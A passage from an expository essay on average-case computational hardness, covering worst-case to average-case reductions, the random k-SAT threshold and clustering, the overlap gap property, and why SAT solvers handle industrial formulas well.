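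**Cryptomania.** Public-key cryptography is also possible, so two people can agree on a secret while everyone listens. An observer who recorded every message might still be unable to predict what they would do with the secret, but could easily forecast simpler quantities, such as the number of messages per day. Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania the closest match to the real world, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

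Even in Minicrypt and Cryptomania, hard-to-predict sequences may be rare outside cryptography. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain that cryptographic conjectures imply learning is intractable when the unknown rule can be any polynomial-size circuit or the examples can come from any samplable distribution. They think efficient algorithms are more likely to exist for narrower learning tasks.

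### When worst-case hardness spreads

For some problems, if a few instances are hard, random instances are hard too. A standard example is computing the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of n entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. In the worst case, computing the permanent is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP.

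Suppose we do the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than n + 1, keeping only remainders. The remainders for enough such primes determine the permanent itself. A solver that works on most random tables can then handle any table M:

1. Fill a second table R with random numbers.
2. Form the tables M + R, M + 2R, and so on up to M + (n + 1)R. Each one, taken alone, is uniformly random.
3. Use the solver to find their permanents.
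4. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so these n + 1 values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of M.

For example, let M have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let R have rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and use the prime 11. The three random-looking tables M + R, M + 2R and M + 3R have permanents 4, 6 and 5 modulo 11. Any quadratic f satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the permanent of M is 12 − 18 + 5 = −1, or 10 modulo 11. Computing it directly also gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

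If the solver fails on at most one random table in 3(n + 1), all n + 1 answers are correct at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes an error as unlikely as we like. For n = 100 the threshold is one table in 303. So if the permanent is hard in the worst case, every efficient algorithm must fail on more than an extremely small fraction of tables. No one has found a comparable way to turn an engineered starting row of Rule 110 into a set of random rows.

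Lattices, regular grids of points in n-dimensional space, provide another example. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai described a distribution of random lattice problems that are at least as hard as the worst case of a related problem, a version of finding the shortest step from one grid point to another. Under the definition of such a reduction in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025), any solver that succeeds with non-negligible probability on random instances, even one far from perfect, must yield an algorithm that solves every worst-case instance with probability at least two-thirds. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) gives discrete logarithms and quadratic residuosity, two problems from number theory, as further examples of problems with worst-case to average-case reductions.

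### The barrier for NP-complete problems

No such reduction is known for any NP-complete problem. The lattice problems in Ajtai's result have short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers, which is a reason to doubt that they are NP-complete.

Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a broad class of reductions almost certainly can't close this gap. The class contains every non-adaptive reduction, meaning one that, like the method for the permanent, generates all its questions before receiving any answers. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow had earlier proved a special case, where each question's distribution doesn't depend on the original instance. They argued that such a reduction would give short proofs that a formula has no solution. A skeptic runs the reduction and lets an untrusted prover answer its random questions. The prover can't claim too many "yes" answers, because each needs a hint. The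 skeptic knows in advance what share should be "yes", and so notices if the prover claims too few. Most complexity theorists doubt that every unsolvable formula has such a proof, even with this advance information.

The barrier applies to a method of proof, so NP-complete problems may well be hard on average. The result does not rule out reductions whose queries depend on earlier answers or reductions that examine the solver's code.

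In *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, Hirahara (2021) overcame these limits for the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions with several layers of "there is" and "for every". One such question is whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the right output for every input. Hirahara proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then algorithms can solve them all in the worst case in time 2^(O(n/log n)). For an input of a million bits, n/log n is about 50,000, so this is a large improvement over 2^n but still far from polynomial. Equivalently, if some problem in the hierarchy needs more time than this in the worst case, then some problem in the hierarchy is hard on average. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't refute that premise, because they don't carry over to NP problems in general.

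Hirahara's proof relied on questions about compression, such as whether a given string has a short program that prints it within t steps. Goldberg and Kabanets (2022), in *A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy*, shortened the argument but kept this ingredient. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, have now shown that it is unavoidable. They compare two versions of the compression question:

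- In the standard version, an algorithm must tell strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have none even when the limit is a polynomial in t, such as t².
- In the mild version, the larger limit is only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string, so the two kinds of string can be much more alike.

When programs may also consult a solver for problems in the hierarchy, the standard version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Proving that average-case easiness implies worst-case easiness therefore means showing that an algorithm for the standard version yields one for the mild version. No one has shown this, and the paper proves that it can't be shown with relativizing techniques, which are those that would still work if every program could consult the same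 oracle.

Other researchers start from stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. In 2025 Ilango and Lombardi proposed obfuscation as a general way to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it still works but how it works is hidden. This approach avoids the barrier, but its conclusion depends on whether secure obfuscation exists.

### P versus NP and the evidence from cryptography

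A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but none of the other four worlds. On December 3, 2026, Fortnow described P versus NP in Computational Complexity as the biggest open question in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a human or a machine to prove it in his lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that many problems once thought hopeless were eventually solved.

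Fortnow's example of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With a billion users, there are about 10^2085 groups of 300 to check, and no one knows a method that is always significantly faster than trying them all. Fortnow noted that even if P ≠ NP, software could still solve the instances people care about. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for such problems might all be too slow to use. Resolving P versus NP would not settle whether forecasting typical instances of a particular system is feasible.

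Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every randomly generated key. Without a proof, their main evidence that a problem is this hard is that skilled people have tried to solve it and failed. That evidence can change suddenly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They also noted that the weaknesses "have always existed", which means that years of failed attacks had not revealed that the problems were easier than people assumed.

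A worst-case to average-case reduction, such as those used in lattice cryptography, doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the worst-case problem may itself be easier than expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm that Anthropic found for lattices with extra algebraic structure. Its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks, but at the sizes now in use it would need vastly more computation than they do. For lattices without that structure, Anthropic found no better attack, and some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for their security.

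## Phase transitions in random constraint problems

Random k-SAT is the standard test case for average-case hardness under a simple distribution. A formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause lists k different variables chosen at random, each paired with a value, true or false, chosen by a coin toss. An assignment satisfies a clause if it matches at least one of the k listed values, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. The clause density is α = m/n, so a formula with 1,000 variables and density 4 has 4,000 clauses.

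As the ratio α of clauses to variables rises in random k-SAT, typical formulas go from having many solutions to having none. This change is abrupt when the number of variables n is large, so it is called a phase transition. For k = 3, physicists place the threshold at about 4.267. Deciding satisfiability is NP-complete in the worst case, yet anyone who knows α can predict the answer for a large random formula without reading it, unless α is close to the threshold. Finding a solution can be much harder than predicting whether one exists.

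### Counting solutions on average

A given assignment violates a random clause of three variables only if it misses all three listed values, which has probability 1/8. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n · (7/8)^(αn) = [2 · (7/8)^α]^n.

The probability that a formula has a solution can't exceed this expected number. When α is above ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19, the bracket is below 1, so the expected number shrinks to zero as n grows. The threshold is therefore at most 5.19.

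This bound is too high because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the mean. With 1,000 variables and density 5, the expected number of solutions is about 10^11, although almost every formula has none. Solutions come in groups because some variables in a solution can change without violating any clause. A clause is satisfied when at least one of its three variables matches it. This can happen in seven ways, and in three of them only one variable matches. At density α, each variable is therefore the only match in 3α/7 clauses on average, and the probability that it is the only match in none is about e^(−3α/7). At density 5, about 12% of the variables in a solution can be flipped individually.

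We can get a better bound by counting only the solutions in which no false variable can be switched to true without violating a clause. Every satisfiable formula has at least one, because we can start from any solution and keep switching variables to true until no further switch is possible. A false variable cannot be switched with probability about 1 − e^(−3α/7), and the condition doesn't restrict true variables, so the expected number of these solutions is about [(7/8)^α · (2 − e^(−3α/7))]^n. Above α ≈ 4.667, this number tends to zero as n grows. Lefteris Kirousis and colleagues published this argument in 1998.

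The physicists predicted the threshold by counting groups of similar solutions. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that this prediction is an upper bound on the threshold for every k ≥ 3. For k = 3, the threshold is at most 4.26678429403.

### The easy-hard-easy pattern

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported that most random instances of several NP-complete problems are easy. They ran search programs on Hamiltonian circuits, graph coloring, satisfiability and the traveling salesman problem. The instances that took longest to solve were concentrated near a critical value of some parameter, such as the average number of links per point in a graph.

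In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how hard random 3-SAT formulas were to solve at different ratios of clauses to variables. They ran the Davis–Putnam procedure on formulas with 20, 40 and 50 variables. The procedure guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The median amount of search was small at low ratios, peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and then fell. About half of the 50-variable formulas at the peak had a solution.

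With few clauses, there are so many solutions that an early guess rarely rules them all out. With very many clauses, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction almost at once. Near the threshold, the program often has to set many more variables before an early wrong guess leads to a contradiction.

The high-density formulas are easy only because they are small. When a formula has no solution, the record of a Davis–Putnam search amounts to a proof by resolution, a simple method of logical deduction. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for random formulas of a fixed high density, such proofs are almost always exponentially long. The exponent gets smaller as the density rises, so the search looks quick at 50 variables. Their theorem covers only resolution, and the algorithms that refuted ETH run faster than any such exponential bound on large enough formulas.

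### What is proved about the threshold

These experiments could not show whether the transition settles at one fixed density as n grows. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the probability of a solution falls from nearly one to nearly zero within a window of densities whose width shrinks to zero as n grows. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (2026) points out that the theorem does not prove that the window's location converges. The theorem does not rule out a window for 3-SAT that is near 4.1 for a million variables, near 4.2 for a billion, and continues to move back and forth as n increases.

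Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) ruled out drift for all sufficiently large k and confirmed the physicists' value in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*. The restriction to large k is serious. Achlioptas and Vorobyev note that the upper-bound estimates, as written, need clauses of at least 3,269 variables.

The general result came in 2026, first from Carenini and shortly afterwards from OpenAI. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) gives OpenAI's exact statement. For every k ≥ 3 there is a fixed number λ > 0 such that, as n grows, the probability of a solution tends to 1 at any fixed density below λ and to 0 at any fixed density above it.

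OpenAI's proof, which Gamarnik rewrote for human readers, adds random clauses one at a time until the last solution disappears:

1. Call a variable frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause can eliminate all solutions only if its k variables are all frozen at the wrong values. If f variables are frozen, this has probability (f/2n)^k.
2. Averaged over the whole process, the expected number of frozen variables is at most about n^(1/k). For a million variables and k = 3, this is 100 times a constant.
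3. It follows that the number of clauses at which solutions run out typically varies by at most about n^(1/2 + 1/k). For k = 3 this is n^(5/6), which becomes negligible beside n.
4. At equal density, a formula on n₁ + n₂ variables is at least as likely to have a solution as two separate formulas, on n₁ and n₂ variables, are to both have one. The threshold for the larger size therefore can't be much lower than both of the thresholds for the smaller sizes, and this is enough to make the sequence converge.

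OpenAI posted this proof on October 6, 2026, in a release of 722 manuscripts. It withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. The threshold theorem doesn't depend on OpenAI's manuscript alone, because Carenini's proof takes a different route and Panchenko (2026) gives another in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*.

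Panchenko also derived a formula for the threshold's location and answered a question that Gamarnik had left open. At any fixed density above the threshold, there is an ε > 0 such that, almost certainly, even the best assignment violates at least εn clauses, so the share of violated clauses does not vanish as n grows. For small k, no one has yet proved that the threshold equals the physicists' value. For 3-SAT, a 2003 analysis of a simple algorithm showed that formulas below density 3.52 almost always have solutions, which leaves a gap between 3.52 and the physicists' value of 4.267.

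### How the solutions break up

The set of solutions changes shape well before it becomes empty. Suppose we link two solutions whenever they differ in only a few variables, and call each connected group a cluster. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) outlines the picture from statistical physics, in which a single cluster contains most of the solutions at low density. At the clustering transition, the solutions become spread across many separate clusters. Closer to the threshold, at the condensation transition, a few clusters contain most of the solutions.

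| k | Clustering | Condensation | Last solutions vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.55 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.12 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.37 |

All these densities are predictions from physics. Florent Krzakala and colleagues calculated the clustering and condensation values in 2007, and the last column follows Achlioptas and Vorobyev.

Clusters can also freeze, meaning that many variables keep the same value throughout a cluster. This is a weaker condition than the one in OpenAI's proof, since a variable may be stuck at "true" in one cluster and at "false" in another. If a search program has set such a variable wrongly for the cluster it is approaching, it can't fix the mistake with a few local changes.

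Clustering alone doesn't stop algorithms from finding solutions. Local search programs, which repeatedly flip variables in violated clauses, solve very large 3-SAT formulas at density 4.2, well above the clustering point of 3.86. In 2016 Raffaele Marino, Giorgio Parisi and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi got closer to the threshold with backtracking survey propagation. Their program estimates how strongly the clusters are biased toward each value of a variable, fixes the most biased variables, and sometimes frees variables it fixed earlier. None of the solutions it found had frozen variables, which suggests that fast algorithms fail once all clusters are frozen. John Ardelius and Lenka Zdeborová had estimated that this happens at density 4.254 ± 0.009 for 3-SAT, by listing every solution of small formulas.

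For large k the gap is much wider. Solutions exist up to a density of about 2^k · ln 2, but the best algorithm with a proven guarantee, published by Amin Coja-Oghlan in 2010, works only up to about 2^k · (ln k)/k. Clustering begins near the algorithm's limit. For k = 10, 2^k · (ln k)/k is about 236, while the predicted threshold for solutions to exist is 709.

### The overlap gap property

The leading explanation for this gap uses the overlap of two solutions, meaning the share of variables on which they agree. An instance has the overlap gap property if some range of overlaps never occurs between good solutions. For example, any two good solutions might agree on either more than 90% of the variables or less than 60%.

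The property rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. The argument needs a stronger version that also covers solutions to two different formulas with some clauses in common, and that keeps the overlap below 60% when the formulas are unrelated. It then works as follows:

1. Draw two independent random formulas with m clauses each. Replace the clauses of one with those of the other, one at a time, to get a chain of m + 1 formulas.
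2. Run the algorithm on every formula in the chain, with the same random seed, and measure how much each output overlaps with the first.
3. The overlap starts at 100%. If every output is a solution, it ends below 60%, because the last formula is unrelated to the first.
4. Suppose that replacing one clause never changes more than 20% of the output. The overlap then can't jump from above 90% to below 60%, so at some point it falls between them.
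5. No pair of solutions has such an overlap, so at least one output is not a solution.

A stable algorithm must therefore fail somewhere along a typical chain, but it could still fail on only a small fraction of random formulas. If it failed on less than one formula in 2(m + 1), all the runs in a chain would succeed together at least half the time, which the argument rules out. For 4,000 clauses, this shows only that the algorithm fails on at least about one formula in 8,000. Proving a higher failure rate requires more elaborate versions of the argument.

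Local algorithms are stable because they set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan were the first to use this stability to prove limits on local algorithms. They studied the problem of finding a large set of points in a random graph, no two of which are linked. The best known algorithms reliably find sets only half as large as the maximum. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) illustrates the method with a different problem, splitting random numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. For 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the best split leaves a difference of roughly 10^−300, while a standard fast method leaves about 10^−15.

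Some versions of the argument compare many solutions at once. In *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property*, Kızıldağ (2025) found the exact point at which such a gap appears in random k-SAT when k grows with n. For large fixed k, a related argument rules out low-degree polynomials, a broad class of algorithms, above a density of about 4.9 · 2^k · (ln k)/k. Going by the leading terms, this density is below the satisfiability threshold only when k is at least 22, so the result is not evidence about 3-SAT.

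### Easy problems with an overlap gap

In random 3-XOR-SAT, each condition fixes whether the number of true variables among three is odd or even. Solutions form clusters above about 0.818 conditions per variable and vanish at about 0.918. They cluster because of the problem's core, which is what remains after repeatedly deleting any variable that appears in only one condition, together with that condition. Above 0.818, the core is large, and each of its variables appears in at least two conditions. Changing one core variable therefore breaks at least two conditions, and repairing each requires changing another variable, which breaks further conditions. In a random core, a few changes seldom repair every broken condition, so two solutions either agree on nearly all of the core or differ on a substantial share of it.

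XOR-SAT has the kind of gap that defeats stable algorithms, but it is easy to solve. Each condition is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and high-school elimination solves 1,000 of them with at most about a billion bit operations. The argument doesn't apply to elimination because elimination isn't stable, and changing one equation can move its answer to a distant cluster. One possible reply is that elimination is a special algebraic trick. It also fails if a small share of the equations are wrong, and cryptographers rely on the apparent hardness of that noisy version.

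Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, found a counterexample that does not involve algebra. They proved that finding the shortest path between two points in a random graph, the kind of problem navigation programs solve, has the overlap-gap property. In sparse random graphs, even low-degree polynomials can find the path. These graphs have few short loops, so if one link of the shortest path is removed, the best alternative may follow a largely different route. Because the shortest path is unstable in this way, any algorithm that finds it must be unstable too.

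*Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) shows that the overlap between solutions depends on the quantity being computed. A random shortest path between two fixed points can share much or little with its counterpart in a slightly altered graph, and this variation doesn't disappear as the graph grows. The tree of shortest paths from one point to all the others behaves much more regularly. Li and Schramm remark that researchers had come to treat the overlap gap property as plausible evidence of intractability in general. The property rules out sufficiently stable algorithms, but the shortest path problem, which can be solved efficiently, shows that it is weak evidence about other algorithms.

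### From random formulas to particular systems

Results about random formulas apply to a real system if its constraints accumulated independently, or nearly so. They can also apply if the real distribution is close enough to the random one in the sense described earlier. Above the physicists' value, the two distributions can differ considerably, because Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved that the probability of a random formula having a solution there is exponentially small in n.

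A designer can easily break this condition by choosing an assignment first and then writing only clauses that it satisfies, which produces a satisfiable formula at any density. An evolutionary process that discards every variant with conflicting constraints could have a similar effect. Almost all random formulas of density 5 are unsatisfiable, but this is no reason to expect the same of systems that exist only because their constraints are compatible.

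Structure can also change the answer in the other direction. A formula might have a million variables in groups of ten, with 42 random clauses within each group. Its density is 4.2, at which a random formula of this size should have a solution. But each group has some chance of being unsatisfiable. Even if that chance were only 1%, the probability that all 100,000 groups had solutions would be about 10^−436. A program can prove in seconds that the formula has no solution by trying the 1,024 assignments for each group separately. The density therefore gives the wrong forecast, and the theory of clusters and overlap gaps is irrelevant to how hard the formula is.

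One remedy is to study more realistic ensembles. *Satisfiability Thresholds for Non-Uniform Random k-SAT* (Rothenberger, 2022) analyzes formulas in which some variables appear much more often than others, as happens in practice. Matching these frequencies would not help with the formula made of small groups, because it differs from an ordinary random formula of density 4.2 in which variables appear together. In both formulas, variables appear in 12.6 clauses on average.

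## Why instances met in practice are often easier

Engineers can check a chip design by turning the question "Can this circuit ever give a wrong output?" into a SAT formula. Any solution describes a bug, and a proof that no solution exists shows that the design is correct. Nobody chose these formulas to defeat an algorithm, and they don't resemble random ones. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report in *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* that the circuit formulas typically have hundreds of thousands of variables. Solvers often finish them in seconds, although handmade formulas with only a few hundred variables can defeat the same solvers.

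### What SAT solvers can do

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which extends the Davis–Putnam search. When the search reaches a contradiction, the solver identifies the earlier guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. If the cause was "variable 3 is true and variable 40 is false", the new clause rules out a quarter of all assignments. For a large random formula with no solution, every resolution proof almost certainly contains a clause that involves a fixed share of the variables, and a clause that long rules out only a tiny fraction of assignments.

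Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that a CDCL run that finds a formula unsatisfiable amounts to a resolution proof, as does a Davis–Putnam search. Every quick run on an unsatisfiable industrial formula therefore shows that a short proof exists. An explanation of these quick runs must cover both why such proofs exist and how solvers find them.

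Solver developers compare their programs at a regular competition. *GraphBench* (2025) describes a collection of 31,024 competition formulas. The number of variables has a median of about 13,000 and a maximum of 26 million, and the number of clauses has a median of about 119,000 and a maximum of 872 million. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential program solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 276 under the same limit. The 2026 set had between 300 and 600 formulas, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

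Solvers still fail on many competition formulas. *SAT-ACT* (2026) tested the solver CaDiCaL with and without guidance from a neural network on 1,200 formulas from 2023 to 2025, and both versions failed on the same 411. Extra computing power can make little difference. In 2026 one parallel solver finished 300 formulas with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per formula. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, five times as much processor time, it finished 301.

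Size is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) used an optimizer to search for 200-variable 3-SAT formulas that take as long as possible to solve, measuring each formula by the fastest of three solvers. The hardest formula they found took 26 times as long as the hardest from an equally large random sample. It was also harder than 78% of the 498 competition formulas of similar size. When the optimizer could vary the number of clauses, it settled on a density near the phase transition, although its only feedback was running time.

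### Treewidth, backdoors and communities

One explanation, that industrial formulas break into nearly separate parts, does not fit most of them. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, and here the network links two variables whenever they share a clause. If the treewidth is w, sets of about w variables repeatedly cut the network into separate pieces, so a program can try the 2^w settings of each set and handle the pieces independently. For 10,000 variables and w = 10, this takes roughly ten million steps. But Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that real formulas typically have large treewidth, and CDCL solvers still solve them easily.

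Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed backdoors in 2003. Their definition relies on propagation, the Davis–Putnam step of filling in forced values. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if propagation settles the rest of the formula for every setting of those variables. For a weak backdoor, propagation need only reach a solution from one setting. If a strong backdoor of b variables is known, the formula can be solved in at most 2^b rounds of propagation.

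Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) report in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* that earlier researchers had found weak backdoors containing about 1% of the variables in many satisfiable industrial formulas. In a formula with 13,000 variables, 1% is 130 variables, which have about 10^39 possible settings. A small backdoor therefore explains a solver's speed only if the solver also finds the right variables and guesses their values well.

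The third proposal is community structure, in which variables form groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual measure is modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the same variables were linked at random. Ten equal groups with no links between them have modularity 0.9.

Zulkoski and colleagues tested these ideas on about 7,000 formulas. They also included two further measures. The backbone is the set of variables frozen across all solutions, and a learning backdoor is one that suffices for a solver that learns clauses and restarts its search. For each measure, they checked how much of the variation in (the logarithm of) solving time it could account for when combined with the numbers of variables and clauses:

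| Measure | Industrial average | Random average | Variation explained, industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth ÷ variables | 0.32 | 0.82 | 5% |
| Weak backdoor ÷ variables | 0.03 | 0.11 | 4% |
| Learning backdoor ÷ variables | 0.35 | 0.64 | 14% |
| Backbone ÷ variables | 0.64 | 0.47 | 18% |
| Modularity | 0.75 | 0.14 | 6% |

Most of these figures are estimates, because exact values are too hard to compute, and the percentages come from different subsets of formulas. Still, it is fairly clear that industrial formulas look very different from random ones, but that these differences barely indicate which industrial formulas can be solved quickly. Even the best combination of five features explained only 29%. But the numbers of variables and clauses alone explained 84% on 4,968 formulas from a single software-testing tool.

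Newsham, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance*, had found a stronger link between community structure and running time. One difference is that they pooled industrial, handmade and random formulas. If industrial formulas are modular but are solved quickly for some other reason, pooling them with random ones still produces a correlation between modularity and speed.

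Mull and colleagues proved that high modularity doesn't guarantee that a formula can be solved quickly. We can add a new variable x to any hard formula, together with the clause "x or y or z" for every pair of existing variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula has a solution exactly when the original does, but every variable is now linked to every other. Combining 100 copies, each with its own variables, gives a formula with modularity 0.99, and deciding whether it has a solution is as hard as for the original formula.

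This construction is artificial, but Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas with communities built in. Unsolvable formulas of this kind almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs if they have fewer than roughly n^(1/10) communities, where n is the number of variables. For a million variables, that limit is only about four, but experiments suggested that the result holds for many more communities.

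Szeider (2022) separates measures that give worst-case guarantees, such as backdoors, from those that only correlate with solving time, such as modularity. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues observe that measures with good theoretical properties seem not to work in practice, and vice versa. Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi, who reviewed the field in 2020, regarded the success of SAT solvers as unexplained.

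Singh and colleagues have since proposed a measure based on how a proof proceeds. They split an unsolvable formula into k chunks and work through them in order, keeping only a summary of what the chunks so far imply for the variables still to come. If each summary has at most c clauses, the formula has a resolution proof of size at most about n · 3^(w+s) · k · c, where w is the width of a chunk and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary needed to derive each new clause. The proof is therefore short if w and s grow no faster than log n, while c and k grow no faster than n.

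They showed that this happens for formulas that check whether a floating-point adder gives the same answer when its inputs are swapped, even though the whole formula has large width. However, a bad choice of chunks can make the summaries exponentially long, and the theorem about CDCL assumes an idealized solver that makes the right choices. So the result shows that short proofs exist for one family of industrial formulas, but only partly explains how real solvers find them.

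### Predicting running time from examples

A practitioner may be content to know how long a solver will take on a formula without knowing why. To predict this time, Leyton-Brown and colleagues ran a solver on many formulas and computed up to 138 features of each, such as its density, statistics of its network of variables, and the progress of short trial runs. They then fitted a regression to predict the logarithm of the running time from these features, and tested it on new formulas.

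Models that predict a solver's running time had a typical error of a factor of about two on random 3-SAT with varying density. At a fixed density of 4.26 clauses per variable, where running times vary more than a hundredfold, the typical error was a factor of about 3.6. Leyton-Brown and colleagues have built such models for four NP-complete problems, covering more than 30 sources of instances and more than 50 solvers. Some of the most accurate predictions were for a problem in planning woodpecker conservation.

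The features also help predict the answer. At the threshold, guessing is right about 50% of the time, but one classifier reached 86%. A decision tree with at most two yes-or-no questions, trained only on 100-variable formulas, was still right more than 65% of the time on formulas with up to 600 variables, which took as long as a day to solve. Its accuracy did not appear to fall as the formulas got larger. A forecaster who can accept some errors may therefore get useful answers without solving the problem.

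These models describe existing solvers on familiar kinds of instances. The version that Leyton-Brown and colleagues prefer averages many decision trees, and it never predicts a time outside the range in its training data, even when a new formula will take far longer than any previous one.

### Is clustering hard only when it doesn't matter?

Clustering means grouping similar data points. Nearly every precise version of the problem is NP-hard, yet simple programs regularly find sensible groups in real data. Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Michael Saks suggested in 2012 that clustering is hard only when the points form no clear groups, in which case perhaps nobody needs the optimal grouping.

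Yonatan Bilu and Linial had already proposed a way to make "clear groups" precise. As Roughgarden explains, an instance is γ-stable if its best solution stays the same no matter how we multiply each distance by its own factor between 1 and γ. Suppose we want to split three points into two groups with the largest total distance between the groups, and the distances are 5, 5 and 1. The best split puts the point that is 5 away from both others in a group by itself, for a total of 10. Another split can win only if the 1 grows more than fivefold relative to one of the 5s, so the instance is γ-stable for every γ below 5.

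Several standard clustering problems, including k-means and k-median, are solvable in polynomial time on all 2-stable instances. One algorithm joins the points into the shortest possible tree, then removes the links whose removal gives the best clusters. It runs on any data, so the user doesn't have to check for stability first, which would be difficult.

Shai Ben-David objected in 2015 that the conditions in such theorems are too strong for real data. In k-median, where each cluster has one of its points as its center, 2-stability requires every point to be more than twice as far from any other center as from its own. If two towns are clusters with centers 9 km apart, the middle 3 km of the line between the centers must be empty. A single house there would violate the condition, even if the two towns were obvious on a map. Relaxed conditions let the best solution change slightly, and many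 of the theorems still hold in a weaker form, with an algorithm that finds nearly the right clusters.

Another problem with the slogan is that grouping can be useful even when the data has no natural clusters. A company placing ten warehouses among evenly spread customers, for example, still saves money with a better grouping. Stability makes sense as an assumption when the goal is to discover groups that really exist, but much less so when the goal is to minimize a cost.

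### Selection for tractability

Protein folding suggests a different reason why natural instances might be easy. Ken Dill's HP model represents a protein as a chain on a grid, where each unit either repels or attracts water. The best fold has the most contacts between water-repelling units. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is NP-hard, yet many small proteins fold within a second.

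The hardness proof for protein folding relies on chains that encode other hard problems. If finding a real chain's lowest-energy fold took an astronomically long search, the molecule couldn't reach that fold quickly either. Cells break down misfolded proteins, and organisms that depend on proteins prone to misfolding tend to leave fewer descendants. Evolution therefore favors chains that fold reliably. These chains don't have to reach their lowest-energy fold, and some proteins work in a different one.

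The same argument applies to any system that must work to survive. If such systems have to reach a useful state in limited time, the survivors are those whose dynamics get there quickly from the usual starting conditions. Engineers select in much the same way when they simplify a circuit they can't verify.

But a process that is quick in nature may still take a lot of computation to simulate. A simulation that advances two femtoseconds at a time needs 500 billion steps to cover a millisecond of folding. Selection acts only on what affects survival, so it may make a protein's final shape predictable while leaving the path to that shape, or the protein's behavior in an unusual environment, very hard to forecast.

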